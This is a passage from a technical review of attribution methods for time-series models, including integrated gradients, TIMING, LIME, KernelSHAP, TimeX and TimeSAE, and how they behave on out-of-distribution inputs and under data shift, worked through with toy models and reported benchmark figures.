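Getnet and colleagues applied the method to a network that recognised seven activities, such as walking and running, with 98.5% accuracy from the ECGs of 54 people. The QRS complexes consistently received low scores, and the parts of the beat around the P and T waves received high ones. The researchers attribute this to the QRS complex changing little during exercise. Another possible reason is that integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by the difference between the input and the baseline, which is small wherever two similar spikes line up. A low score there means the spike's departure from the resting trace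 contributed little, but the network could still rely heavily on the spike to locate the rest of the beat. The researchers report no quantitative comparison with a zero baseline.

### TIMING keeps part of the series unchanged

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, adapt integrated gradients to time series. They make two criticisms of the zero-baseline version. Scaling every value down together can produce series outside the training distribution, and it never tests what happens when the relation between time steps breaks down. Their remedy is to scale down some values while the others keep their original size. With a mask M that is 1 for the values to scale and 0 for the rest, the points on the path are

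α(M ⊙ x) + (1 − M) ⊙ x,

where ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry.

In a simpler variant, RandIG, the mask selects individual values at random. TIMING instead keeps whole segments of single channels unchanged. By default, it draws 50 segments, each 10 to 48 time steps long. In the main experiment, which uses hospital data with 32 channels over 48 hours, this leaves roughly 60% of the values unchanged at any point on the path. To save time, the method draws a new mask at each point instead of computing a full path for every mask. A value's score is its average slope over the points where the mask scaled it, multiplied by the value. The scores no longer satisfy completeness.

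The two criticisms call for opposite remedies. Keeping more original values brings the altered series closer to x, but scaling one segment while its neighbours stay unchanged creates the kind of jump that makes occlusion unreliable. Suppose the input is (10, 10) and the masks scale x1 alone as often as they scale both values. For the jump model, x1's score is 0 when both values shrink together and −18 when only x1 shrinks, since the path then runs from (0, 10) to (10, 10). The average is −9, although ordinary integrated gradients gave the correct score of 0. The level model's score for x1 stays at −24, because x1 still passes through every level from 0 to 8.

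This happens even though the altered series can be closer to the training data. The point (5, 10) is about 3.2 units from the diagonal band, compared with 4.2 for (5, 5), but only (5, 10) activates the jump model's extra term. Being closer to the training data therefore does not guarantee a better explanation.

### What TIMING's test measures

Jang and colleagues also introduced a new metric, the Cumulative Prediction Difference (CPD). It removes values one at a time, from the highest absolute score to the lowest, and adds up the changes in the output:

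CPD = Σ ‖f(xₖ) − f(xₖ₊₁)‖₁, for k = 0 to K − 1.

Here xₖ is the series after k removals, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes in all class probabilities. A higher CPD counts as better.

The metric addresses the problem that opposite effects can cancel when many values are removed at once. Suppose removing one value raises the probability of death from 60% to 80%, and removing the next lowers it to 55%. The net change is only 5 points, although both values mattered. CPD counts the two changes separately, as 20 and 25 points, and doubles them because the probability of survival changes by the same amounts.

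The main test used a recurrent network that predicted whether intensive-care patients in the MIMIC-III database would die in hospital. With K = 50, integrated gradients ranked by absolute score had a CPD of 0.342 (higher is better), TIMING 0.366 and TimeX++ 0.027. Two learned-mask methods, Extrmask and ContraLSP, had 0.204 and 0.013. Integrated gradients thus did better than Extrmask on CPD, but it had done worse on an older measure, the share of predictions that stay the same when 10% of the values are removed at once. On that measure, Extrmask scored 0.930 and integrated gradients 0.974 (lower is better).

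CPD can also query the model on unfamiliar inputs. It replaces removed values with zero or the average, so every query after the first uses an altered series that may be unlike the training data. A large change in output raises the score whether it comes from lost evidence or from poor extrapolation. For the jump model at (10, 10) with zero fill, removing x1 first moves the forecast from 10 to 28 and then to 0, a total change of 46. Removing x2 first moves it from 10 to 0, where it stays, a total of 10. The ranking that puts x1 first therefore scores higher, even though x1 is the irrelevant value.

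The fill also made a large difference to the scores on the hospital data:

| Method | CPD with zero fill | CPD with average fill |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 0.172 |
| RandIG (random single values) | 0.350 to 0.354 | 0.174 to 0.175 |
| TIMING (segments) | 0.366 | 0.177 |

Switching from zero fill to average fill roughly halved every score and reduced TIMING's lead from 0.024 to 0.005. The standard errors were about 0.021 and 0.011 respectively, so both leads are close to or below their standard errors. If the methods explained the same trained networks, the differences between them may be more reliable than these errors suggest. With zero fill, TIMING made larger gains in other tests, raising CPD from 0.752 to 1.578 on data from simulated boilers and from 0.925 to 1.173 with a convolutional network on the hospital data.

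Jang and colleagues attribute the gain from segments partly to better handling of out-of-distribution inputs. They do not test this directly, because they do not measure how far the points on either path lie from the training data. The comparison with RandIG changes which values stay together, but it also changes how many stay and which temporal relations the method disrupts.

Their tests of different settings are suggestive but have the same limitation. With ten short segments, which keep about 4% of the values, CPD was 0.345, almost the same as for ordinary integrated gradients. With the default setting it was 0.366, and with 100 long segments, which keep about 85%, it was 0.363. These results would fit the idea that staying close to the original series helps. However, the metric removes only 50 of 1,536 values, so keeping more values also makes the path more like the inputs the metric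 uses. That resemblance can improve a method's score without making it describe the model's behaviour on real patients any better. The larger lead under zero fill fits this explanation, since TIMING also scales values towards zero.

On an artificial task where the relevant values are known, TIMING and integrated gradients performed nearly equally. TIMING had an average precision of 0.926 and recall of 0.434, compared with 0.918 and 0.433 for integrated gradients. An experiment to separate the explanations would need to keep the masks and averaging the same and vary only how realistic the altered series are.

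### Choosing a different path

Completeness does not determine which path is right, because the scores add up to the same total along every path with the same endpoints. The two orders in the jump model's Shapley calculation are both paths from (0, 0) to (10, 10). Changing x1 first gives scores of 0 and 10, and changing x2 first gives −18 and 28, so both pairs sum to 10.

Guided integrated gradients uses the model's slopes to choose the order in which values change. At each step, it moves the values with the smallest absolute slopes towards the input and leaves the rest unchanged. Kapishnikov and colleagues designed it to avoid regions with large, irregular gradients. They can also limit how far the path strays by forcing it to return to the straight line at fixed anchor points. For the jump model, the method changes x1 first and gets the correct scores, although its path passes through (10,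 0), which is far from any training series. For the level model, it still gives −24 and 10. No path from (0, 0) can do better, because the slope for x1 depends only on x1, which must rise from 0 to 10 on every path.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) keeps the straight path but multiplies each gradient by a weight that rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the simplest version, the weight is α. The level model's scores then change from −24 and 10 to −9.6 and 5, so x1 still appears more important than x2. The scores now add up to the output at the input minus the average output along the path. Kamalov and colleagues tested the method on three simple formulas with artificial noise in the gradients, where it cut the variance of the scores to about a third. These tests don't show whether the method behaves better on unfamiliar series.

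*Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2026) computes integrated gradients for a series' frequencies, or for its trend and seasonal cycle, instead of its time steps. In the paper's example, a network separates slow oscillations from fast ones. The frequency map identifies the relevant frequency, while the time map shows only a repeating pattern. If the transformation is linear, as with frequencies, a path that is straight in the new description is also straight in the original, so with the same baseline the network receives exactly the same altered series. The gain in realism comes from choosing a different baseline, such as the same load curve without its daily cycle, which keeps the series at its usual level.

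Methods that follow the data manifold address the problem more directly. Martino and Tschiatschek describe several alternatives:

- Manifold integrated gradients follows the shortest route through a manifold that a generative model has learned. It therefore depends on that model as well as on *f*.
- Geodesic integrated gradients measures distance by how strongly the output of *f* responds to changes in the input. This can avoid steep regions, but a region where *f* is flat need not contain real data.
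- Expected gradients averages over straight paths from many baselines, usually real examples from the data. The endpoints are realistic, but the points between them may not be.
- FRInGe, their own method, moves the input until the predicted class probabilities are equal, following a shortest path between the two predictions. It needs no chosen baseline series, but equal class probabilities do not make an input realistic.

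FRInGe also needs class probabilities, so it does not apply directly to an ordinary forecast, and its experiments used only images.

A path inside the manifold requires a baseline on the manifold and a continuous route from it to the input. There may be no such route between a normal rhythm and an arrhythmia if every intermediate trace is physically impossible. A generative model can hide this problem by generating intermediate traces that only look plausible. It can also go out of date, like the replacement models used for conditional filling.

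Even when every point on the path is a real series, the scores depend on the model's slopes across the manifold, which the data do not determine. In the earlier example, the model is x2 + c(x1 − x2) and the two values are always equal in the data. Integrating the gradients from (10, 10) to (12, 12) gives scores of 2c and 2(1 − c). These are 0 and 2 when c = 0, and 100 and −98 when c = 50, although the two models make the same forecast for every real series. Keeping only the part of each gradient that points along the manifold would give both models scores of 1 and 1. These scores equal the models' conditional Shapley values, so they don't distinguish the two models.

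## Methods that fit a surrogate to the model

A surrogate's explanation describes *f* only to the extent that the surrogate agrees with *f*, so its accuracy depends heavily on which series the method uses to compare them. LIME compares them on altered copies of a single series, while other methods fit one surrogate to a whole dataset.

### How LIME explains one series

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021), in *TS-MULE*, adapt it to forecasting, where it works as follows:

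1. Cut the series into M segments.
2. Draw a random list of M zeros and ones. A 1 keeps a segment, and a 0 replaces it with a fill such as zero or the mean.
3. Run *f* on the altered series and record the output.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times, giving more weight to altered series that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the lists of zeros and ones.
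6. Use the coefficient of each segment as its score.

The linear model's coefficients w minimise

Σₖ πₖ [f(xₖ) − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼzₖⱼ]² + Ω(w),

where xₖ is the k-th altered series, πₖ is its weight, and zₖⱼ is 1 if that series keeps segment j and 0 otherwise. Ω penalises complexity, often by limiting how many segments can have a nonzero coefficient. The linear model never receives the measurements themselves, only the zeros and ones. A coefficient therefore estimates how much the output changes when a segment returns, and every value in the segment gets the same score.

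LIME is still used for time series. *ExplainTS*, a 2026 benchmark, supplies LIME explanations for 102 of its 103 classification datasets. This shows that LIME nearly always produces an explanation, but not that the explanation is faithful to the model.

### A good fit to series that never occur

Suppose each value in (10, 10) is its own segment and the fill is zero. Keeping or filling each segment gives only four combinations, so LIME can query the model on all of them. The table gives the results for an equally weighted fit without a complexity penalty. R² is the share of the variation in the four outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

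| | Series queried | Plain model | Jump model | Level model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both values | (10, 10) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep x1 only | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep x2 only | (0, 10) | 10 | 28 | 34 |
| Keep neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| **Coefficients for x1 and x2** | | 0 and 10 | −9 and 19 | −24 and 10 |
| **R²** | | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |

The surrogate reproduces 85% of the variation in the jump model's outputs, which most users would consider a good fit. Yet it gives x1 a score of −9, although x1 makes no difference to the jump model on real data. The score is worse for the level model, even though the surrogate fits that model perfectly. The fit is perfect because setting x1 to zero adds 24 to the forecast whether or not x2 is present, and a linear surrogate can represent that effect exactly. Users therefore can't tell from R² that the map for the plain model is correct and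 the one for the level model is misleading. R² measures agreement on four series, three of which lie outside the training support.

The closeness weights make the problem worse here because, of the four series, only (0, 10) activates the extra term, and it is closer to the original than (0, 0) is. If the weight halves with each value removed, the jump model's coefficients become −12 and 16. If (0, 0) gets almost no weight, they approach −18 and 10, the same scores as occlusion. A series can be close to the original without being close to the training data. *Source code for lime_timeseries*, from the explanation library DIANNA, offers cosine, Euclidean and time-warped distances, all measured between the altered series and the original.

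With more segments, almost none of the series used in the fit are real. If LIME keeps or replaces each of ten segments with equal probability, only one query in 1,024 is the unaltered series. The average query has five filled segments and four or five borders between original and filled segments. When the fill creates a jump at those borders, nearly all the regression data come from series with several jumps.

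More samples would only estimate the −9 more precisely, though they can help with other errors. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) gives an artificial example in which the class depended on a steady oscillation across the whole series, but LIME's complexity limit made it highlight only a few time steps. Averaging 100 runs with different random seeds recovered the whole wave because the runs selected different time steps. Averaging can't remove an error that every run shares, such as the jump model's response to zero fill.

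A dishonest developer can also build a model that misleads explainers that work by sampling altered inputs, even when the surrogate fits the model well locally.

### Changing the segments and the fill

Ordinary LIME can also perturb a series by adding random noise to individual points. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) argues that this breaks the dependence between neighbouring values, and that it is unclear whether "local" should mean nearby in time or similar in past values. The review also warns that explanations at successive time steps can differ drastically even when the underlying model is stable.

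TS-MULE tries to divide a series into segments that contain whole patterns. It offers equal windows and windows that grow exponentially towards the end of the series. It also offers slope segmentation, which uses the matrix profile, a record of the distance between each short window and its closest match elsewhere in the series. Slope segmentation places borders where that distance changes sharply. Another method sorts the values into a few levels and treats each unbroken run at one level as a segment.

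Schlegel and colleagues tested these segmentation choices by replacing the highest-scoring values with zero and comparing the change in forecast error with the change from altering random positions. A score above 1 means the explanation did better than random. On road-traffic forecasts made from 72 time steps, slope segmentation scored 3.39 for a convolutional network and 9.29 for a recurrent one, while exponential windows scored 0.55 and 0.62. Equal windows did well on air-quality forecasts made from only 24 steps. The choice of segments can therefore determine whether LIME beats random scores on this test. But the test also replaces values with zero, so maps that describe how the forecaster reacts to zeros may score well.

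*LIMESegment* (Sivill and Flach, 2022) changes how LIME divides a series into segments, alters them, and defines a local neighbourhood. It looks for homogeneous segments. Lecture slides from the University of Würzburg relate this task to change-point detection, which looks for the times when a series starts to behave differently. Sivill and Flach report better results than earlier adaptations of LIME on a variety of classification tasks.

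Better segments can reduce some of the damage. When a segment of an ECG is filled with zeros, a border at the resting level creates a smaller jump than a border at the top of the QRS spike. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) suggests that more meaningful segments also help the surrogate approximate the model's decision. This helps if the approximation improves on realistic series. If it improves only on the altered series, the surrogate may be describing the model's extrapolation more accurately, as it does for the level model.

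In *Local Explanation Methods for Time Series Classification Models*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) focus on how the series is altered. They criticise an earlier adaptation, LEFTIST, which replaces an interval with noise, a straight line or a piece of another series. They point out that random noise has no meaning in a record of a country's electricity use. Their own method alters a random interval in one of four ways: it stretches or compresses the interval in time, multiplies its values by a constant, adds noise to them, or cuts the series down to that interval.

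Adding noise to values distorts a series less than replacing them with noise. In the earlier channel, which has a standard deviation of 1, neighbouring values typically differ by 0.2. If the series has a range of 6, adding noise at 5% of that range raises the typical difference to about 0.47, compared with 1.4 for full replacement. Multiplying an interval by a constant can still break its relation to the rest of the series. For example, raising x2 alone from 10 to 12 activates the jump model's extra term.

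These alterations also change what a score means. For example, a high score for stretching an interval shows that the prediction depends on the speed of a movement. A user may want to know that, but the score doesn't measure the interval's total contribution. Stretching also changes the length of the series, and many classifiers accept only one length.

### KernelSHAP as a regression

KernelSHAP uses the same kind of linear surrogate but chooses the weights so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values. For a list that keeps s of the M segments, Nguyen and colleagues give the weight as

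π = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s segments from M. The formula divides by zero when s is 0 or M, and in practice this means that the surrogate must match *f* exactly on the fully replaced series and on the original.

For the jump model at (10, 10), these two conditions set the constant term to 0 and make the coefficients add up to 10. The other two queries have equal weight, so the regression minimises (0 − w₁)² + (28 − w₂)². The solution is w₁ = −9 and w₂ = 19, the Shapley values calculated earlier. The equally weighted LIME fit gives the same coefficients only because there are two segments.

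KernelSHAP doesn't weight perturbed series by how close they are to the original. With ten segments, an ECG that keeps one real segment and fills in the other nine gets the same weight, 0.1, as an ECG that keeps nine. One that keeps five gets about 0.0014, one seventieth as much. Shapley values require this symmetry, so changing the weights would produce a different kind of score. A user who dislikes the symmetry can choose a better fill instead.

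### Surrogates for a whole dataset

A surrogate can instead be trained on many real series and *f*'s outputs on them. *TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) fits one that predicts a forecaster's output from features the user defines in advance. It then computes SHAP values for the surrogate with TreeSHAP, an algorithm for models built from decision trees. These values can be exactly right for the surrogate but wrong for the forecaster if the two reach similar forecasts in different ways.

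TimeX makes the surrogate much more like the original model (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023, *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*). It divides a classifier into an encoder, which turns a series into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a predictor, which turns the embedding into class probabilities. It then copies the encoder's weights and trains the copy on masked series, along with a new predictor and a network that generates the masks. This requires access to the model's weights, so TimeX can't explain a model that can only be queried. Oublal and colleagues criticise TimeX for depending on knowledge of the model's structure.

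The surrogate learns from pairs of series. Its consistency loss is

(1/N²) Σᵢⱼ [D(zᵢ, zⱼ) − D(zᴱᵢ, zᴱⱼ)]²,

where N is the number of series in a training batch, zᵢ is the original encoder's embedding of the complete series i, and zᴱᵢ is the surrogate's embedding of its masked version. D is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. If the original encoder gives two ECGs a similarity of 0.9 and the surrogate gives their masked versions 0.4, the squared difference is 0.25. The loss pushes the surrogate to treat two masked series as similar when the original treats the complete ones as similar, without forcing the embeddings themselves to match. A second loss does the same for predictions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, between the two sets of class probabilities.

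The masks contain only zeros and ones. Queen and colleagues explain why with a case where the class depends on one value being larger than all the others. Suppose that value is 10 and another is 4. A continuous mask could multiply the first by 0.5 and the second by 0.9, which leaves 5 and 3.6. The first value is still larger, but the mask gives the irrelevant value a higher weight. On ECGs, continuous masks lowered AUPRC from 0.472 to 0.401.

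TimeX protects against unreliable outputs on off-distribution inputs, because *f* receives only complete series during training. The surrogate also receives masked series, but it is trained on them. The extra terms in the jump and level models are zero on every real series, so the surrogate cannot learn them from *f*'s outputs. Even if the copied weights include such a term, training can correct it once masked series make it nonzero. Like Hase, Xie and Bansal's extra training, this method trains a model on altered inputs, but it leaves *f* unchanged. *TimeX++* (2024) does query *f* on generated series.

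Fitting a surrogate adds the risk that the map describes the surrogate instead of *f*. If x1 and x2 are almost always equal and *f* uses only x2, a surrogate that keeps x1 and hides x2 can reproduce *f*'s behaviour almost perfectly. Its map then marks x1, which *f* does not use. Comparing their predictions on new series from the same source would not reveal that the two models use different inputs.

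Even on the training series, the losses don't fully determine the surrogate, because both compare only relations between pairs. If *f* gives two patients a 90% and a 20% chance of disease, a surrogate that gives them 10% and 80% has the same divergence between them. As written, the prediction loss doesn't penalise swapping the two classes. Starting from the original encoder's weights may make such solutions unlikely, but a user should still compare the surrogate's predictions directly with *f*'s.

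Tests that remove one loss show how much the map depends on the surrogate's training. On an artificial dataset where the class depends on how often a spike occurs, AUPRC was 0.832 with both losses, 0.232 with the embedding loss alone and 0.263 with the prediction loss alone. On ECGs, the corresponding figures were 0.472, 0.162 and 0.370. Each comparison used the same classifier throughout, so the differences came from the explainer.

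With both losses, TimeX had the highest AUPRC on three of four artificial datasets and on the ECGs, where integrated gradients came second with 0.418. On the fourth artificial dataset, integrated gradients scored 0.869 and TimeX 0.867. Queen and colleagues also hid the lowest-scoring values from the original classifier and measured how well it performed. On the simulated boilers, the classifier's area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of performance, was on average 27.8% better with TimeX's scores than with Dynamask's. However, this test feeds masked series to the original classifier, which TimeX's training avoids, so part of the gap could come from how the classifier handles missing values.

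### Fitting the surrogate to the worst shift

Substituting x1 for x2 goes unnoticed only while the two inputs remain correlated. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) opens with the same problem. Its example black box outputs 1 when x2 is at least zero, and the surrogate outputs 1 when x1 is at least zero. If the inputs are perfectly correlated, the surrogate always matches the black box. If they become independent after deployment, the surrogate no longer reliably matches the black box, even though the black box hasn't changed.

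Their remedy, ROPE, chooses the surrogate E that does best under the worst shift in a set Δ:

min over E of max over δ in Δ of the average loss ℓ(E(x), f(x)), with x drawn from p_δ.

Here p_δ is the training distribution with every input moved by the same amount δ, and ℓ measures disagreement. Because this is hard to compute, they minimise an upper bound that uses the worst δ for each training example separately. Their set Δ limits both the largest change to any feature and the sum of the changes, which favours shifts in a few features.

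They tested ROPE on three datasets, none of which contained time series:

- bail outcomes for 31,000 defendants in two US states;
- school records for 19,000 students in two districts;
- health records for 22,000 patients in two Californian counties.

Each surrogate was built on one group and applied to the other. The table shows the share of cases in which the surrogate agreed with a five-layer neural network, first in the original group and then in the new one. The MUSE method produces rules.

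| Surrogate | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic model | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, several logistic models | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |

The fairest comparison is between LIME and the version of ROPE with several logistic models, because both use the same number of local models. On the bail data they start level, but LIME drops 15 points and ROPE drops 5. The methods differ in more than the worst-case objective, so that objective may not explain the whole gap. A small drop also doesn't mean that a surrogate is faithful to the model. The single logistic model doesn't drop at all on the school data, but it agrees with the network only 57% of the time in either group.

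These figures are for stored explanations. Lakkaraju and colleagues kept a few local LIME models from the first group and used the nearest one for each new person. Running LIME afresh for each new case would avoid this loss of agreement, but each run would still depend on altered inputs.

In another test, the black box was a logistic regression, so its true coefficients were known. The researchers trained it on one group in the bail data and built the explanations on the other. The distance between the true coefficients and the surrogate's was 2.69 for ROPE with one logistic model, 4.37 for LIME and 4.28 for SHAP. Closeness in coefficients is stronger evidence of faithfulness than agreement on outputs, but the test covered only a very simple black box.

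This kind of robustness can make a surrogate misleading about current forecasts when the shifts separate inputs that normally move together. Suppose a linear surrogate must imitate the jump model around (10, 10), where the absolute changes to the two values sum to at most 3. A surrogate that predicts x2 is exactly right for real series but can be wrong by 4, for example at (7, 10). The surrogate with the smallest worst-case error has a slope of −0.67 for x1 and 1.67 for x2, which reduces the largest error to about 1.3. These slopes are useful to an engineer who expects the first reading to drift by itself, but they misrepresent how the model produces today's forecast.

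The choice of Δ is therefore important for time series. A recalibrated sensor usually shifts a whole stretch of readings together, and a limit on the total change can exclude such shifts, because moving 96 readings by 1 unit each adds up to a total change of 96. ROPE's mathematics also allows other sets, including one in which all the readings in a channel move by the same amount. With that set, the jump model's extra term would stay at zero, so the surrogate x2 would remain exactly right.

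No well-known study has made measurements like those of Lakkaraju and colleagues for time series. The closest evidence comes from Oublal and colleagues, who compare explainers, including TimeX and TimeX++, on shifted series and conclude that many current methods are sensitive to the shift.

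## When the deployed data themselves change

At (6, 6), below all its training data, the level model forecasts 12 instead of 6. The attribution correctly reports the model's slopes there, −3 for x1 and 1 for x2, so the error is in the forecast.

If the real series have dropped from about 10 to about 6, no explainer can fix the problem, and the engineer needs to retrain the forecaster on series at the new level. For the jump model at (10, 10), the engineer should instead keep the forecaster and change the explainer, because the forecast of 10 is sound and only the score of −18 that occlusion with zero fill gives x1 is misleading.

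Retraining can make a stored explanation out of date. Suppose the engineer retrains the level model on the new series and the extra term disappears. The new model forecasts 6 at (6, 6), with slopes of 0 and 1. A stored report that still shows slopes of −3 and 1 describes the old model. Nothing is wrong with the forecaster or the explainer, and someone only has to recompute the attribution.

Experiments on shifted data rarely separate these situations, because they usually report one score for each explainer before the shift and one after. The score can drop because the model is extrapolating, because the explainer was fitted to old data, or because the test is harder.

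### How TimeSAE explains a series

Oublal and colleagues designed TimeSAE partly to cope with shifted data. It describes each series using a list of learned patterns, called concepts. An encoder gives every concept an activation and sets any activation below a learned threshold to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the series from the remaining concepts. The list has about one and a half times as many concepts as the series has values, but training penalises each active concept, so only a few describe any one series. The decoder also contains masks for the time steps and channels that the concepts affect, and these masks together give the attribution.

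Training minimises the sum

reconstruction error + η × (number of active concepts) + change in output + α × inconsistency + λ × counterfactual loss,

where η, α and λ set the balance. The change in output is the squared difference between the outputs of *f* on the original series and on the rebuilt one. The counterfactual loss compares the outputs of *f* after changes to individual concepts. It pushes changes to the same concept to have similar effects, and changes to different concepts to have effects that one can tell apart.

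The inconsistency term is the part of the loss meant for unfamiliar data. It combines concepts from different training series in a new way and decodes the result into a series. The loss rises if the encoder fails to recover the same concepts from that series. This prepares the encoder for new combinations of familiar patterns, but it helps less with data from a new sensor whose noise matches none of the concepts.

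Oublal et al. also prove that TimeSAE ranks two concepts correctly by their effect on *f* if its error is below half the difference between the true effects. For example, if the true effects are 0.30 and 0.10, a correct ranking is guaranteed when the error is below 0.10. In their main shift test, the estimated error rose from 0.063 to 0.082. They could not check the condition after the shift because the true effects there are unknown.

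### Scores before and after a shift

They compared four explainers in six settings. In the first, they trained and tested the explainers on ETTh1, a set of hourly oil temperatures and loads from an electrical transformer. The other five settings each involve a shift:

- from ETTh1 to ETTh2, similar records from another region;
- from ETTh1 to ETTm1, which has a different time resolution;
- from weather data to ETTh1;
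- from one dataset of human activities to another;
- from elite long jumpers to intermediate ones.

The table shows AUPRC without a shift and under two of the five shifts, with the relative loss from the first column in brackets.

| Explainer | ETTh1, no shift | ETTh1 to ETTh2 | Weather to ETTh1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.418 | 0.388 (7%) | 0.352 (16%) |
| TimeX | 0.702 | 0.611 (13%) | 0.572 (19%) |
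| TimeX++ | 0.719 | 0.628 (13%) | 0.583 (19%) |
| TimeSAE | 0.741 | 0.641 (13%) | 0.598 (19%) |

These figures do not support Oublal and colleagues' conclusion that TimeSAE degrades markedly less than earlier methods. TimeSAE loses the same share of its score as TimeX and TimeX++, and slightly more in absolute terms. Integrated gradients loses the least, though its score may also have started closest to chance. Judging how far 0.388 is above chance would require knowing the share of points marked as important.

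TimeSAE keeps the highest AUPRC under all five shifts. Its lead over TimeX++ is between 0.010 and 0.018, but the standard deviation across ten runs is 0.03 to 0.04 for both methods, so the lead is about as large as the uncertainty in the averages.

Integrated gradients' score drops from 0.418 to 0.352 in the weather column, even though the method has no explainer to train. If the forecaster, the test series and the baseline had all stayed the same, its maps of ETTh1 and its score would have too, so the drop suggests that something besides the explainers' training data changed. The description of the shift tests identifies the explainers' training data but not the forecaster's. If the forecaster was also trained on the old data, the scores reflect both an outdated explainer and a forecaster extrapolating beyond its training data.

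The paper's faithfulness score is more favourable to TimeSAE, at least in one test. The score is the squared change in the output of *f* when the concepts that an explanation marks as relevant are switched off and the rest are decoded. A larger change counts as better. From ETTh1 to ETTh2, TimeSAE's score fell by 1.4%, from 2.12 to 2.09, while the scores of TimeX and TimeX++ fell by about 3% and that of integrated gradients by 6%. TimeSAE's drop was the smallest, but it was also smaller than the variation between runs. In the weather test, however, TimeSAE's score fell by 8%, while those of TimeX and TimeX++ each rose by about 2%.

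Extrapolation can also produce a high score of this kind, because *f* evaluates a series that the decoder generated. If the decoder turned (10, 10) into (0, 10), the jump model's forecast would rise by 18 and add 324 to the score, although x1 does not affect the forecast for real series. A shift makes such errors more likely, since the decoder learned from the old data what a series looks like.

### Which points should count as important?

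Computing AUPRC requires a list of the points that truly matter. For the artificial data in the TimeSAE experiments, the list follows from how the researchers built the series. For ECGs, it is the QRS complex. In general, they count a point as important if it changes the predicted label. An oil-temperature forecast is a number, not a label, and they give no rule for that case.

The omission matters because almost any change to a recent reading will move a forecast a little. Nearly every point is important if a movement of 0.01 degrees is enough, but perhaps only the last few readings are if it takes a full degree. The rule would also have to specify how to alter each reading, because a list made by replacing readings with zero would wrongly mark x1 as important for the jump model, and an explainer that made the same error would get a better score for it.

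Scores on different datasets are not directly comparable either. In a separate comparison without shift, which used a Transformer as the black box, TimeSAE had an AUPRC of 0.741 on ETTh1 and 0.836 on ETTh2, so ETTh2 was the easier dataset. TimeSAE's score of 0.641 after the shift is 23% below its 0.836, and TimeX++ also loses 23%. TimeX, however, had only 0.469 on ETTh2 in that comparison, so its 0.611 after the shift would be a gain of 30%. Training on the wrong region seems unlikely to improve an explainer that much.

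The more likely reason is that the results come from different set-ups. Integrated gradients scored 0.418 on ETTh1 in the shift tests but between 0.58 and 0.63 for each of four black-box models in the separate comparison. In a third set of results, which repeats the shift from ETTh1 to ETTh2, TimeX falls from 0.416 to 0.401, a loss of under 4% that would make it the most robust of the four explainers. The experiments are reasonable evidence that explainers score worse on data from elsewhere, but they can't be used to rank the explainers by the size of the drop.

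Oublal and colleagues credit the inconsistency term for TimeSAE's robustness, but they tested its effect on artificial data without any shift. Removing the term lowered AUPRC from 0.741 to 0.695 and the faithfulness score from 2.12 to 1.61. This shows that the term helps in general, but not that it protects against shift. Testing that would require removing the term and checking whether the drop between ETTh1 and ETTh2 grows.

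### Correct predictions with suspicious maps

A model can keep giving the right answer after a shift while its explanation maps become harder to trust. In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) studied this with photographs of wild animals from four camera locations. They trained networks on some locations, tested them on another, and produced the maps with Grad-CAM, a gradient method for image networks. Some networks identified the animal correctly at the new location, but their maps highlighted tree branches.

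With ordinary training, a fidelity score for the maps fell from 0.778 at familiar locations to 0.584 at new ones. It also fell with two training methods designed to make predictions robust to shift, from 0.742 to 0.597 with GroupDRO and from 0.612 to 0.520 with IRM. IRM's score fell the least but was the lowest in both places, which is another reason to be wary of ranking methods by how much their scores fall. On tabular scientific data about urban land, a score for how well the explanations agreed with scientific expectations fell from 0.535 to −0.113.

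Grad-CAM may highlight the branches for either of two reasons. The network may really use them, because they appeared with certain animals at the old cameras, and be correct at the new one only by chance. The map is then accurate and gives a useful warning. Alternatively, the network may recognise the animal properly and Grad-CAM may misrepresent what it uses. Li and colleagues favour the first reading, so they attribute what they call unreliable explanations to the model. The falling fidelity score suggests that the maps may also have become less accurate.

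Their remedy changes the model. During training, they take two inputs x and x′ with the same label from different locations, and blend them in a random proportion τ. They then penalise any difference between

the map of τx + (1 − τ)x′ and τ × (map of x) + (1 − τ) × (map of x′).

A map that spreads importance evenly would trivially satisfy this requirement, so the method also penalises the total size of the maps. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 53.0% at new locations and from 77.5% to 79.5% on a second image benchmark.

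These gains are evidence that constraining explanations can help a model generalise, but the constraint does not ensure that the model uses the right features. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so its gradient maps satisfy the condition perfectly even if it relies entirely on branches. Blending is also riskier for time series than for photographs. A blend of two unaligned ECGs contains two sets of QRS spikes, so the training would teach the network to give consistent maps of traces that no heart produces. Like Hase, Xie and Bansal's extra training, the method does not help with a model already in use.

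### Explanations that outlive their model

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) measures how much can still be learned about a retrained model from an old explanation, using card transactions. The study has one author, one dataset and one kind of detector, and it explains each transaction as a row of 376 features, not as part of a series. But it is one of the few attempts to measure explanations that have gone out of date.

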